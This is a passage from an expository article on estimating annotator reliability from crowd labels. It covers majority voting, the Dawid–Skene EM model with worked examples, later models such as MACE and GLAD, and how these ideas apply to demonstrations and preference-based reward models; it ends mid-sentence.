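# Estimating how reliable annotators are from crowd labels, and applying it to demonstrations and preferences

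## Why not simply take the majority vote?

Label aggregation means combining several people's conflicting answers to one question into a single answer, usually to train or test a machine-learning system. The questions tend to be small and numerous, such as which animal a photograph shows or whether a comment is abusive. Researchers call each question an *item* and whoever answers it an *annotator*. An annotator can also be a program. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) counts pretrained algorithms and fixed decision rules as annotators, and *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) uses eleven language models as a crowd.

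ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision, holds roughly 14 million annotations from about 25,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. Each worker sees only a fraction of the items, and workers differ in knowledge and care. Statisticians usually assume that every item has a true label, which they call a *latent label* because no one observes it. They have to infer it from the labels the annotators gave.

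The obvious way to infer the correct label is to count votes, and this works better than one might expect. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) bought ten labels per item from Mechanical Turk workers on five language tasks. In one task, workers read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first. The majority of ten matched the expert label 89.7% of the time, while experts agree with one another on this material 91% to 96% of the time. In another task, workers chose among three meanings of "president" in 177 sentences. The majority disagreed with the expert label on only one sentence, by nine votes to one, and inspection showed that the expert label was wrong.

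The theory behind vote counting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who considered in 1785 a group deciding between two alternatives, one of them correct. If the members vote independently, and each is right with the same probability above one half, the majority is right more often than any single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. Three voters who are each right 80% of the time reach 89.6% together. Three at 60% reach only 64.8%, so a weak crowd needs many members. (Below one half the theorem runs backwards, and each added pair of voters makes the majority worse.)

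Condorcet's argument assumes that voters are independent and, in this simple form, equally accurate. Real annotators vary in accuracy. Snow and colleagues found that some workers were very accurate, others were careless, and a few gave answers that were close to noise.

### What equal votes throw away

Take three annotators, A, B and C, who answer yes/no items independently. A is right 90% of the time, B and C 60% each. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two of them are:

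$$0.9\cdot0.6\cdot0.6 \;+\; 2\cdot(0.9\cdot0.6\cdot0.4) \;+\; 0.1\cdot0.6\cdot0.6 \;=\; 0.792$$

The majority vote is correct 79.2% of the time, while A's labels alone are correct 90% of the time. Adding B and C lowers accuracy by almost eleven percentage points, even though both are better than a coin toss.

Sorting the items by how B and C voted shows where the loss comes from:

| B and C | Share of items | Votes for A's answer | How often A is right |
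|---|---|---|---|
| both agree with A | 34% | 3 of 3 | 95% |
| one agrees with A | 48% | 2 of 3 | 90% |
| both disagree with A | 18% | 1 of 3 | 80% |

The majority overrules A only in the last row, and there it throws out a correct answer four times in five.

The 80% in that row comes from a calculation that recurs in every method for weighting annotators. Suppose A answers yes while B and C answer no. If the latent label is yes, the probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is no, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. Each of these numbers is a *likelihood*, the probability of the observed answers given an assumed value of the latent label. The first is four times the second, so if yes and no were equally common beforehand, the odds are four to one for yes, or 80%, even though the majority answered no.

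The same reasoning gives a general rule, which Berend and Sapir (2001) state in terms of odds in *Optimality of the Expert Rule Under Partial Information*. An annotator who is right with probability p has odds p/(1 − p). The rule multiplies the odds of everyone who voted yes, does the same for everyone who voted no, and chooses the side with the larger product. Here A's odds are 9, and B and C have odds of 1.5 each, which multiply to 2.25, so the rule chooses A's answer even when B and C both disagree. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the rule becomes a weighted vote in which each annotator's weight is the logarithm of their odds. A's weight is about 2.20 and B's about 0.41, so it would take six annotators of B's quality to outvote A. An annotator who tosses a coin has odds of 1 and therefore a weight of zero. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that no other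 rule does better, provided that the annotators err independently, the two answers are equally likely beforehand and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad.

The accuracy lost by weighting annotators equally depends on how much their reliability differs. If B and C were each right 75% of the time, their odds would multiply to 9, equal to A's odds, and the majority vote would be as accurate as A alone, at 90%. If B and C were each right 80% of the time, the majority vote would be more accurate than A, at 92.8%.

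A single accuracy per annotator can still be too coarse, since people often make one kind of mistake more than another. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) work through an item that two annotators put in category 1 and a third puts in category 2. The third annotator gives the label 2 to 80% of the items that belong in category 2 and to only 10% of those in category 1, so this vote is eight times as likely if the item belongs in category 2. The other two votes together favor category 1 by a factor of about four, but 80% of all items belong in category 2. Combining the votes with this base rate gives a probability of 0.11 that the majority is right.

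Vote counts are a poor guide to confidence for the same reason. In the 90/60/60 example, the winner of a two-to-one vote is 90% likely to be right if A voted for it, but only 20% likely if A voted against it. Singer and colleagues compared vote shares with actual accuracy on 39 datasets labeled by people and found that majority voting was underconfident on the whole, meaning that its answers were right more often than their vote shares would suggest. On Snow and colleagues' sentence-pair labels, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.9 percentage points. Methods that estimate each annotator's accuracy tended to be overconfident, though the best-known of them had a smaller gap on those sentence pairs, at 6.8 points.

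### Nobody knows who is best

This arithmetic assumes that the accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% are known. In practice they rarely are, and Berend and Sapir call this assumption very restrictive.

One could measure annotators' accuracies by including test items with known answers. This works, but it takes many items to get a precise estimate. An annotator who gets 80 of 100 test items right might have a true accuracy anywhere between about 72% and 88%, which is a wide range for setting weights. The ImageNet workers gave about 560 labels each on average, so even this rough check would have used nearly a fifth of their work on questions whose answers were already known. The supposedly known answers can also be wrong, as the "president" sentence showed. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) considers experts with records of past successes and failures, such as scores on these test items,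 and proves that no rule for turning such records into a decision is best for every possible set of true accuracies. A best rule does exist if one assumes how accuracies are distributed among experts in general.

Passonneau and Carpenter point out that relying on one trusted annotator instead raises the question of how anyone determined that the annotator could be trusted. Agreement between annotators doesn't show that they are reliable either, because two people who get every yes/no question wrong will agree perfectly.

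We need the annotators' accuracies to find the correct labels, but we also need the correct labels to find the accuracies. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a model that estimates both at once from the pattern of disagreement among annotators. Their annotators were doctors who had taken histories from the same patients. Nearly all later work in the field builds on this model.

Majority voting is still a reasonable default. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) compared weighted and unweighted voting on several simple labeling tasks and found a statistically significant difference on only one, the sentence-pair task, where researchers think the annotators vary more in ability than usual. Weighting also requires knowing which annotator gave which label and having enough labels from each annotator to judge their reliability. It seems worth the trouble mainly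 when annotators differ a lot.

### Demonstrations and preferences

Researchers later extended the idea from labels to two other kinds of data that people give machines. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) says that a person can teach a robot or a simulated character by showing it what to do or by judging what it does.

Showing produces *demonstrations*. At each moment the robot is in some *state* (the position of its arm, the image from its camera) and takes some *action* (a movement of the joints). A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and a *demonstrator* is a person or program whose recorded actions a policy is trained to imitate. The simplest method is behavior cloning, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, presents as ordinary supervised learning: the state is the input, the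 demonstrator's action is the correct output, and nobody has to specify what the task is for. In the version that *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) sets out, training looks for the policy parameters θ that make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here s is a recorded state, a is the action taken in it, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability the policy gives that action. The sum is the logarithm of another likelihood.

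Every recorded pair counts once in that sum, whoever produced it. If two careless operators steer left around an obstacle and one skilled operator steers right, a policy that fits the data perfectly will go left two times in three. In effect, the operators still get equal votes. The usual terminology tends to obscure this. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy from one or more proficient agents, "collectively referred to as the expert", which doesn't allow for one agent being better than another. But demonstrators make mistakes. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) gives the example of a person who moves the robot to the right although the object is on the left. Because cloning aims to match the person's behavior, it aims to copy such mistakes too.

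Taking a majority vote in each state would rarely help with demonstrations, even if all demonstrators were equally good. Two people driving the same robot seldom pass through exactly the same state, so most states have only one recorded action.

Judging can produce *preferences*. An annotator sees two options, say two answers from a chatbot or two short clips of a robot walking, and picks the better one. Annotators who do this are usually called raters. Comparisons are popular because most people find it easier to choose between two paragraphs than to give either of them a number. A learning algorithm needs the number all the same, and the standard bridge is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each option x a score r(x) and sets the probability that a rater prefers x to y at

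$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+e^{r(y)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}}$$

How often the rater picks x depends only on the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, the rater picks x half the time. If x scores 1 higher, the rater picks it about 73% of the time, and if x scores 2 higher, about 88%.

A *reward model* is a function, usually a neural network, that computes such a score for any behavior or text. Engineers train it by maximizing the likelihood of the raters' choices, so that chosen options score higher than rejected ones. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's outputs in place of the raters, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. Ibrahim and colleagues list ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama among the systems trained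 this way with large amounts of crowd labels. Mistakes in the comparisons can affect much of the policy's behavior, because the policy is trained on the reward model's scores and gets no direct feedback from the raters.

The Bradley–Terry formula allows for error. When two options' scores differ by 1, a rater picks the lower-scored one 27% of the time. But the formula has no term for the rater, so this error rate is the same for everyone.

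Weighting annotators by accuracy requires a correct answer to compare them with, and what counts as correct depends on the kind of data. For labels, it is the item's true class, such as whether a photograph shows a wolf or a dog, which someone could in principle find out. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that there may be no objective class for sentiment or artistic quality. For demonstrations, it is the action that the best policy would take in the same state, though nobody has that policy to compare with. For preferences, it is the option with the higher score, assuming that all raters share the same scores. This is the strongest of the three assumptions, since it rules out raters who disagree because they value different things. Nitzan (2012), in *Which rule is better*, treats people with different preferences as one problem and people who want the same thing but differ in ability as another.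 The weights computed above for A, B and C address only differences in ability.

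## How does the Dawid–Skene model estimate accuracy without an answer key?

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had no correct answers to check their doctors against. Walter and Irwig, who worked on the same problem in epidemiology, point out that assuming a senior clinician is always right, though tempting, biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. Suppose a senior and a junior doctor each get a yes/no question right 90% of the time, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time. If the senior's answers are taken as the truth, the junior will seem only 82% accurate, because the senior's mistakes count against the junior.

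Dawid and Skene tested their method on ratings from five anesthetists, who scored the health of 45 patients before surgery on a scale from 1 to 4. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) explain in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that the anesthetists read a standard form about each patient instead of questioning the patients. The first anesthetist read all the forms three times, several weeks apart, and the other four read them once, which gives seven ratings per patient and 315 in total. All seven ratings agree for only 16 of the 45 patients, and the first anesthetist's own three ratings differ for 13.

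### The model

Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, call this the first model-based approach to annotation that they know of. It describes how the labels could have come about. Each item i has a latent label z_i, which is class k with probability ρ_k. Annotator j then reports a label y_ij, with probabilities that depend on the latent label and on the annotator:

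$$P(z_i=k)=\rho_k, \qquad P(y_{ij}=\ell \mid z_i=k)=c^{(j)}_{k\ell}$$

The numbers ρ_k are the class frequencies. The numbers c^(j)_kℓ form annotator j's *confusion matrix*, a table with one row for each true class and one column for each label the annotator can report. Each row sums to 1. A perfect annotator's matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The model also assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that once the true label is known, one annotator's errors don't help predict another's. Annotators' labels can still be correlated, but only because they depend on the same true label. Under this assumption, two people who are each right 80% of the time on evenly split yes/no questions will agree on 68% of them, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins.

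The labels alone can carry information about accuracy. Take annotators A, B and C from the previous section, who are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. A agrees with B on 58% of the items and with C on 58%, but B and C agree with each other on only 52%. Someone who saw only the labels would notice that A agrees with the others more often than they agree with each other. If the annotators' errors are independent and all three are better than chance, the natural explanation is that A is more accurate.

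To use all such patterns at once, Dawid and Skene look for the class frequencies and confusion matrices that make the observed labels as probable as possible. The likelihood adds up the probabilities for every class that an item could belong to:

$$L=\prod_i \sum_k \rho_k \prod_j c^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}$$

The inner product multiplies one factor for each label the item received. An annotator who skipped the item contributes no factor. The manual for Stan, a statistical programming language, describes extending the model to allow for skipped items as relatively straightforward. An annotator who labeled the item three times, as the first anesthetist did, contributes three factors. This treats the three labels as independent, which seems optimistic, since a doctor may misjudge a patient for the same reason every time.

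Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this is a naive Bayes model, the kind used in early spam filters. Engineers train a spam filter on messages already labeled as spam or not spam, but here the items' correct labels are unknown.

### Estimating both at once

If we knew the latent labels, we could estimate each annotator's confusion matrix by counting. For the class 2 row, we would count how often the annotator reported each label for items in class 2. If we instead knew the matrices and the class frequencies, we could use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each class for each item. *Expectation-maximization* (EM) alternates between these two calculations, using the latest result of each as the input to the other.

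The E-step (for expectation) computes the probability T_ik that item i belongs to class k:

$$T_{ik}=\frac{\rho_k\prod_j c^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_m \rho_m\prod_j c^{(j)}_{m,\,y_{ij}}}$$

The M-step (for maximization) then counts, but with fractions. An item that is 70% likely to be in class 2 counts as 0.7 of a class 2 item:

$$\rho_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i T_{ik}, \qquad c^{(j)}_{k\ell}=\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=\ell}T_{ik}}{\sum_{i}T_{ik}}$$

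N is the number of items, and the sums in the second formula run over the items that annotator j labeled. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. The result is an estimated confusion matrix for each annotator and a probability of each class for every item.

### Where the voting weight comes from

The previous section weighted each annotator's vote by the logarithm of their odds of being right. That rule is a special case of the E-step. Suppose there are two classes, yes and no, and annotator j is right with the same probability p_j in both. This is the *one-coin model*, in which each annotator has a single accuracy instead of a whole matrix. A yes vote from annotator j then has probability p_j if the truth is yes and 1 − p_j if it is no. Dividing the E-step formula for yes by the one for no, and taking logarithms, gives

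$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{labels})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{labels})}=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{yes}}}{\rho_{\text{no}}}+\sum_j s_{ij}\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

where s_ij is +1 if annotator j voted yes on item i and −1 if they voted no. The item is more likely yes than no when the right-hand side is positive.

The first term shifts the estimate toward the more common class, sometimes by a lot. If only 5% of items are yes, a single yes vote from an annotator who is right 90% of the time raises the probability of yes to just 32%.

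If there are K classes and an annotator's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong labels, the same calculation gives a weight of log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). This weight is zero when p is 1/K, rather than one half as with two classes. On a four-class question, an annotator who is right only 40% of the time gives each wrong label 20% of the time, so their vote still doubles the odds of the class they chose against any other class.

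### One round by hand

Suppose A, B and C label five items with 1 or 0. A gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. B gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. C gives 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The majority labels are 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, and EM can start by treating these as true.

A agrees with the majority on all five items, B on four and C on three. Five items are too few to conclude that A is always right, and an accuracy of 5/5 would give A's vote infinite weight. A common fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each annotator's record, so that the estimated accuracy is (agreements + 1)/(5 + 2). This gives 6/7 for A, 5/7 for B and 4/7 for C. Their odds of being right are 6, 2.5 and 1.33.

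For the E-step, assume that the two classes are equally common. On item 2, A and B vote 1 and C votes 0, so the odds for 1 are

$$\frac{6\times 2.5}{1.33}=11.25,$$

which is a probability of 11.25/12.25 = 0.918. On item 5, A and C vote 1 and B votes 0. The odds are 6 × 1.33/2.5 = 3.2, and the probability is 0.762.

| Item | A | B | C | Majority label | Probability that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
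| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.952 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.918 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.952 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.918 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.762 |

Items 2 and 5 both have a two-to-one vote, but a dissent from B counts for more than a dissent from C. After one round, EM has not yet changed any label, but it has assigned each one a different degree of confidence.

The next M-step uses these probabilities in place of the majority labels. A's agreements now add up to 0.952 + 0.918 + 0.952 + 0.918 + 0.762 = 4.50 instead of 5, so A's accuracy falls from 0.857 to (4.50 + 1)/7 = 0.786. B's accuracy falls from 0.714 to 0.711, and C's from 0.571 to 0.547. With these accuracies, the probability for item 5 drops to 0.643.

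The probability that A is right about item 5 keeps dropping in later rounds, to 0.581, then 0.547, and eventually to 0.5. The accuracies of A and B both settle at about 0.69, and C's settles at exactly 0.5 because C agrees with them on two of the four items where they agree with each other, as expected from random guessing. Once C's labels carry no weight, item 5 has only A's label against B's, and there is no evidence about which of them is more accurate. The probability was 0.762 after one round because EM started from majority labels, and C's vote had given A the majority on item 5. Five items are far too few to rank three annotators, and here more rounds of EM remove a conclusion that the data never supported.

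### Bias is not the same as unreliability

A confusion matrix can represent annotators whose mistakes lean one way. Imagine a moderator who checks comments for abuse and would rather flag too much than too little:

| True class | Reports "abusive" | Reports "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| abusive | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| harmless | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If half the comments are abusive, this moderator is right 67.5% of the time. The one-coin model would give both of their labels the same weight, 0.73, but their "harmless" label is much stronger evidence than their "abusive" label. The label "harmless" is 0.40/0.05 = 8 times as likely for a harmless comment as for an abusive one, so a comment they label harmless probably is harmless, and the label's weight is log 8, or 2.08. The label "abusive" is 0.95/0.60 = 1.58 times as likely for an abusive comment as for a harmless one, so its weight is log 1.58, or 0.46.

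If only 10% of comments are abusive, the moderator's accuracy drops to 45.5%, worse than tossing a coin, because most comments are harmless and the moderator flags most of those. A one-coin model that used this accuracy would give the moderator a negative weight, treating each of their labels as mild evidence for the opposite label. Yet the moderator judges comments exactly as before, and their "harmless" label still multiplies the odds that a comment is harmless by 8.

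An annotator's labels are worthless only if the rows of their matrix are identical. Someone who reports "abusive" 70% of the time regardless of the comment has a row of 0.7 and 0.3 for both classes, so their labels never change the odds that a comment is abusive. Such an annotator is called a *spammer*, even if they are merely confused. If the larger numbers are off the diagonal, the annotator is *adversarial*. Their labels tend to be the reverse of the truth, for whatever reason, so the E-step treats each label as evidence for the other class. Paun and colleagues note that one can tell biased, spamming and adversarial annotators apart by their matrices.

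Real experts can be biased too. Pullin and colleagues fitted the model to data from five dentists who judged from X-rays whether teeth were decayed. The first four were very accurate on healthy teeth and less so on decayed ones, while the fifth was much better at detecting decay than at recognizing a healthy tooth. All five called 1,880 teeth healthy, and only the fifth reported decay in another 789, which a majority vote would call healthy. The model also gives the fifth dentist's lone reports of decay limited weight, since this dentist often reports decay in healthy teeth, but unlike a majority vote, it allows for the other four missing some decay.

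This flexibility increases the number of quantities to estimate. With K classes, each annotator's matrix has K(K − 1) free entries, which is 2 for yes/no questions, 12 for the anesthetists' four-point scale and 90 for ten classes. Fitting the model to the anesthetists' data means estimating 63 quantities, including the class frequencies, from 315 ratings.

### Why EM climbs, and where it can get stuck

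Dawid and Skene call EM "slow but sure". It is sure in the sense that the likelihood never goes down from one round to the next. To see why, take any set of probabilities T_ik that sum to 1 for each item. Because the logarithm is a concave function, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, and therefore

$$\log L\;\ge\;\sum_i\sum_k T_{ik}\,\log\frac{\rho_k\prod_j c^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}}{T_{ik}}$$

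The E-step chooses the T_ik for which the two sides are equal. The M-step then chooses the frequencies and matrices that make the right-hand side as large as possible, and fractional counting turns out to be the exact solution. The left-hand side is still at least as large as the right, so the likelihood must have risen or stayed the same. (With imaginary answers added, as in the example above, what EM climbs is the likelihood multiplied by a mild prior.)

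This guarantees that a round never lowers the likelihood, but not that EM ends at the highest likelihood, as the five items from before show. If we leave out the imaginary answers and start from C's labels instead of the majority's, C agrees with the supposed truth on all five items and gets an accuracy of 1, while A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4. In the E-step, an annotator with an accuracy of 1 can't be overruled, so the inferred labels are C's labels again, and EM stops after one round. Any small change to the three accuracies lowers the likelihood. But starting from A's labels, which here are also the majority labels, leads to a solution in which A is always right, B is right 80% of the time and C 60%. The solution with a perfect C has only 42% of this solution's likelihood.

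Starting EM from B's labels gives a third solution, in which B is perfect. It has exactly the same likelihood as the solution in which A is perfect, but the two give item 5 different labels. The standard advice is to run EM from several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. That would rule out the solution in which C is perfect, but it would not settle whether A or B is right about item 5.

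EM also fails if every item starts with equal probabilities for every class. In the M-step, all the rows of an annotator's matrix come out the same, because each class contains an equal fraction of every item. Every annotator then looks like a spammer, so the E-step returns equal probabilities again. *Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting* (Zhao, Boyett and colleagues, 2011) describes this starting point as a saddle point. EM never leaves it, even though the likelihood is higher nearby.

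The usual remedy is to start EM from the votes. In the version that Zhao and colleagues describe, an item's starting probabilities are its vote shares, so a patient with four ratings of 3 and three of 4 starts with a probability of 4/7 for class 3 and 3/7 for class 4. If most annotators are better than chance, these probabilities are already fairly close to the truth, and EM only has to improve them.

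Starting from the votes also keeps the classes matched to their names. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, show that for models of this kind, swapping two classes, along with their frequencies and their rows of error rates, does not change the likelihood. Four classes can therefore be arranged in 24 ways that fit equally well, only one of which has the right names. With two classes, this is the sign ambiguity, in which reversing the truth and every annotator's reliability together leaves the fit unchanged. Swartz and colleagues rule out the rearrangements with explicit constraints, such as requiring that people in each class be more likely to get the correct label than any particular wrong one. Starting from the votes has much the same effect in practice, as long as the majority is usually right.

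### What happened with the anesthetists

Dawid and Skene's fit put 18 patients in class 1, 19 in class 2, 5 in class 3 and 3 in class 4. The results look reasonable for the two large classes. Based on these classes, 48 of the first anesthetist's 54 ratings of class 1 patients were 1s, or 89%.

The anesthetists gave a 4 in only 15 of their 315 ratings, and seven of those went to patient 11, the only patient whom everyone put in class 4. The fit put two other patients in class 4. Patient 36 had four ratings of 3 and three of 4, and the fit put the probability of class 4 at 100% for this patient. Patient 2 had five ratings of 3 and only two of 4.

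This could have happened because the second anesthetist gave a 3 to all five patients that the fit put in class 3, so the estimated probability that they would give a 4 to a class 3 patient is zero. They did give a 4 to patients 2 and 36. In the E-step, the zero therefore makes the probability of class 3 zero for both patients, whatever their other ratings are. Both patients are then entirely in class 4, so the next M-step produces the same zero. This is the same problem as with the perfect annotator, but in only one cell of one matrix. As a result, the first anesthetist seems to have been right in only four of nine ratings of class 4 patients, mostly because of these two patients.

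Zhao and colleagues call these results suspicious, noting that most of the 1979 probabilities are 0 or 1 despite the disagreement among raters. Their own method gives patient 36 a 73% chance of being in class 3. However, it averages the probabilities implied by each rater's label separately, instead of multiplying the evidence as the E-step does, so it would give milder probabilities in any case. They also say that the class frequencies are redundant, which would be true if each patient's class probabilities were free parameters, but in the likelihood above they follow from the frequencies and the matrices. The complaint about zeros seems right to me for this data, but I don't think it shows that the original method is incorrect.

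Pullin and colleagues kept Dawid and Skene's model and added a mild prior, roughly as if each anesthetist had already rated eight patients in every class and got 60% of them right. With such a prior, no estimated probability can be exactly zero. The refit agrees with the 1979 classes on 41 of the 45 patients and moves the other four down by one class:

| Patient | First anesthetist's ratings | Other four ratings | 1979 class | Class in the refit |
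|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 3, 3, 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 4, 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 36 | 4, 3, 3 | 4, 3, 4, 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 38 | 2, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 3, 3 | 3 | 2 |

Patient 2 now has a 98% chance of being in class 3. The 1979 fit placed patient 3 in class 2 with certainty, on a vote of four to three, but that probability is now 60%. Nobody knows these patients' true classes, so the comparison can't prove either fit right. However, all four changes involve the two rare classes, where each row of a confusion matrix is estimated from a handful of patients. Zhao and colleagues, citing Dawid and Skene, warn that with so many parameters it would be naive to expect the usual large-sample guarantees to hold.

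## What did later models add, and how much does it help?

Estimating a full confusion matrix for each annotator takes more labels than most annotators give. In Phrase Detectives, an online game, players decide whether a phrase in a text introduces something new, refers back to something already mentioned, states a property or refers to nothing. The version that Paun and colleagues used has 43,161 labels from 294 players on 5,892 items. With four classes, each player's matrix has 12 free entries to estimate. Players gave 147 labels on average, but half of them gave 13 or fewer.

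The simplest remedy is to estimate fewer numbers. The one-coin model needs one accuracy per annotator. A class-conditional model needs K, one accuracy a_jk for each true class, and spreads the annotator's mistakes evenly over the wrong labels:

$$c^{(j)}_{kk}=a_{jk}, \qquad c^{(j)}_{k\ell}=\frac{1-a_{jk}}{K-1}\quad\text{for } \ell\neq k$$

For Phrase Detectives this means 294 numbers with the one-coin model, 1,176 with the class-conditional model and 3,528 with full matrices. The savings come at a price. The one-coin model can't represent the moderator from the previous section, who flags too much. The class-conditional model can, but it can't represent someone who takes wolves for dogs and never for cats. (With only two classes there is only one wrong label, so the class-conditional model and the full matrix are the same thing.)

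A model can also use a single matrix for the whole crowd, which takes just 12 numbers for Phrase Detectives. This pooled model corrects for mistakes that everybody tends to make, but it goes back to counting everyone's vote equally.

### Learning from the rest of the crowd

A prior keeps the full matrix and makes it less sensitive to small samples. The previous section used fixed priors, which amount to adding a few imaginary labels to each annotator's record. A *hierarchical* model estimates from the data what those imaginary labels should be. In the version that Paun and colleagues describe, each entry of an annotator's matrix comes from a score b, and the annotators' scores scatter around a typical value for the crowd:

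$$b_{jk\ell}\sim \mathrm{Normal}(\mu_{k\ell},\,s_{k\ell}^2), \qquad c^{(j)}_{k\ell}=\frac{e^{b_{jk\ell}}}{\sum_m e^{b_{jkm}}}$$

If the spread s turns out to be small, all annotators get nearly the same matrix, as in the pooled model. If it is large, each annotator's own labels determine their matrix.

For example, in a one-coin version, suppose the crowd's accuracies center on 80%, with a spread such that the prior counts as 20 imaginary labels, 16 of them right. An annotator who was right on 3 of 5 items gets an estimate of 19/25, or 76%, because five items are weak evidence against the crowd's average. An annotator who was right on 300 of 500 gets 316/520, or 61%.

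This works badly if the crowd has no typical member. In Phrase Detectives, a handful of very good players provided most of the labels, and many weaker players provided the rest. The normal distribution has one peak, so it pulls the estimates for both groups toward a middle where few players belong. The hierarchical model got 89% of the labels right, while Dawid–Skene without the hierarchy got 94%. Paun and colleagues suggest that a prior with several peaks might suit such a crowd better.

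### Separating knowledge from guessing

Some paid annotators answer as fast as they can without looking. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, build their model around this habit. On each item, annotator j reports the true label with probability θ_j. Otherwise the annotator is spamming, and picks label ℓ with probability ξ_jℓ whatever the item is:

$$P(y_{ij}=\ell\mid z_i=k)=\theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[\ell=k]+(1-\theta_j)\,\xi_{j\ell}$$

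The symbol **1** equals 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. The model needs K numbers per annotator, as many as the class-conditional model, but it allows an annotator to have a favorite wrong answer, as long as it is the same for every true class. One good Phrase Detectives player labeled 21% of the "property" phrases as new but only 6% of the phrases that referred back, and MACE requires these two rates to be equal. It also assumes that annotators are always right when they try, which Hovy and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

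With two classes, the formula gives a neat result. Adding the two diagonal entries of the matrix gives 1 + θ_j, so

$$\theta_j=c^{(j)}_{11}+c^{(j)}_{22}-1.$$

The MACE formula exactly fits any yes/no annotator for whom this value is not negative, so for two classes MACE describes the same annotators as Dawid–Skene, except the adversarial ones. The moderator flagged 95% of abusive comments and passed 40% of harmless ones, which gives θ = 0.35. In MACE's terms, the moderator recognizes the right answer 35% of the time and otherwise says "abusive" 92% of the time.

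Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, use the square of the same quantity as a *spammer score*. It is 0 for a spammer and 1 for a perfect annotator. Someone who is right 90% of the time in both classes scores 0.64, and so does someone who is right only 10% of the time, because reversing that person's labels makes them just as useful. For more classes, the score measures how much the rows of the matrix differ:

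$$S_j=\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<m}\sum_{\ell}\left(c^{(j)}_{k\ell}-c^{(j)}_{m\ell}\right)^2$$

Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't depend on how common each class is. Seven Phrase Detectives players confessed to spamming. Their median accuracy was 55%, because they nearly always answered "new" and most phrases are new. Dawid–Skene's matrix for one of them had a probability of at least 0.92 for "new" in every row, and MACE gave the same player a θ of 0.00.

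In Dawid–Skene, a spammer whose estimated rows are identical doesn't change the odds, as Passonneau and Carpenter also noted, but a real spammer's estimated rows are rarely identical. Someone who labels ten yes-items and ten no-items by coin toss may well say yes to seven yes-items and four no-items, and each yes then gets a weight of log(0.7/0.4), or 0.56. Raykar and Yu's algorithm adds a prior that pulls each annotator's score toward zero, estimates from the data how hard to pull, and drops the annotators it pulls hardest. Raykar and Yu report labels at least as accurate as those of earlier methods, from far fewer annotators. The main benefit may be financial, since a requester who knows who the spammers are can stop paying them.

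A prior can also make MACE much better at estimating how reliable annotators are. Hovy and colleagues compared θ with each annotator's actual accuracy on three of Snow and colleagues' tasks. On the "president" sentences, where nearly all annotators are almost always right, the correlation was only 0.44 with plain EM. It rose to 0.90 with a prior under which most annotators either nearly always try or hardly ever do, though the inferred labels were 99% correct with both methods.

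### Hard items and different skills

All the models so far assume that an annotator is equally accurate on every item of a class. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), dropped this assumption for yes/no questions. Their model, GLAD, gives each annotator an ability α_j and each item an easiness β_i, which is always positive:

$$P(y_{ij}=z_i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_j\beta_i}}$$

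An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, and 62% of the time on an item with an easiness of 0.25. An ability of 0 means the annotator is guessing, and a negative ability means the annotator is adversarial.

The log odds of a correct answer are α_jβ_i, and this product is also the weight of the vote. If both classes are equally common, the weighted vote on item i is therefore

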